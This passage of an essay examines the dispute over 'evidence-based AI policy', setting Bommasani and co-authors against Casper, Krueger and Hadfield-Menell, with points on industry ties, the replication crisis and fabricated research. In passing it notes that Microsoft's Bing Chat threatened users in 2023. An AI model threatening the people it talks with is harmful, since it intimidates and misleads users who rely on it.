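If some of the evidence is unreliable, governments could demand better evidence before they act. This is part of a wider dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued for it in *Science* in 2025, saying that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. A 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others proposed that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, because a costly rule aimed at the wrong risk wastes effort and can be hard to undo.

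Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that high standards of evidence can become a cause of delay. They list ways in which the available evidence is skewed before anyone starts weighing it:

- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
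- Researchers study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive output, more than subtle bias or effects on society.
- A danger that has not yet occurred leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose. A note was later added to the article to say that several had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Readers should know about such ties, though they do not make the argument wrong.

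The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable. They mainly propose rules that produce it, such as requirements for companies to document and report risks, which they think need less proof in advance than rules restricting what companies can build. The *Science* article also argues for policy that generates evidence. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it imposes something expensive, such as blocking a model's release. That depends mainly on how bad the outcome could be and whether a later rule would come in time.

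Contamination of the research literature is a good reason to look harder at a striking result before acting on it. But if officials may act only on settled evidence, anyone who benefits from inaction can gain by adding confusing papers to the literature, and software now makes such papers easy to produce. There is no documented case of this in AI. Tran and colleagues make a related complaint about companies that call for evidence-based policy and then cite less evidence than almost everyone else.

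Other proposals are meant to improve the evidence itself. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. He wants NeurIPS, the large AI conference, to develop agreed positions as the UN's climate panel does, through repeated discussion rather than voting, and with standard terms for how certain each finding is. A group that argues over a claim for months is more likely to find its weak points than a lone analyst with a deadline. But the conference could not simply trust its own papers, since it has accepted some with hallucinated references, and even leading economists praised the MIT preprint before they came to doubt it.

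Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI researchers to adopt rules from other sciences, such as registering predictions before an experiment, using large enough samples, and publishing negative results. They cite large projects that tried to repeat earlier studies. In psychology, only 36 of 100 attempts gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. In cancer biology, a team planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, finding effects 85% smaller on average than the originals. Hardly any of the original papers can have come from spinning software or chatbots, which did not exist or were little used at the time, so ordinary weak research is probably a bigger problem for policy than machine-altered text.

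Their three rules would do less to prevent made-up data. Someone who invents data can also register a prediction and choose a large sample size. Giving another researcher access to the data is a better test, but requiring access does not guarantee it. One economics journal required authors to deposit their data, and a 2006 study found that only 68 of 266 had done so.

A government office could apply that test itself to the few studies that a decision depends on. Before relying on a study of a company's AI tool, for example, an analyst could ask the author for confirmation from the company, or for the name of an independent economist who has seen the data. Some honest authors would have to refuse because of confidentiality agreements, and their studies would carry less weight than they deserve.
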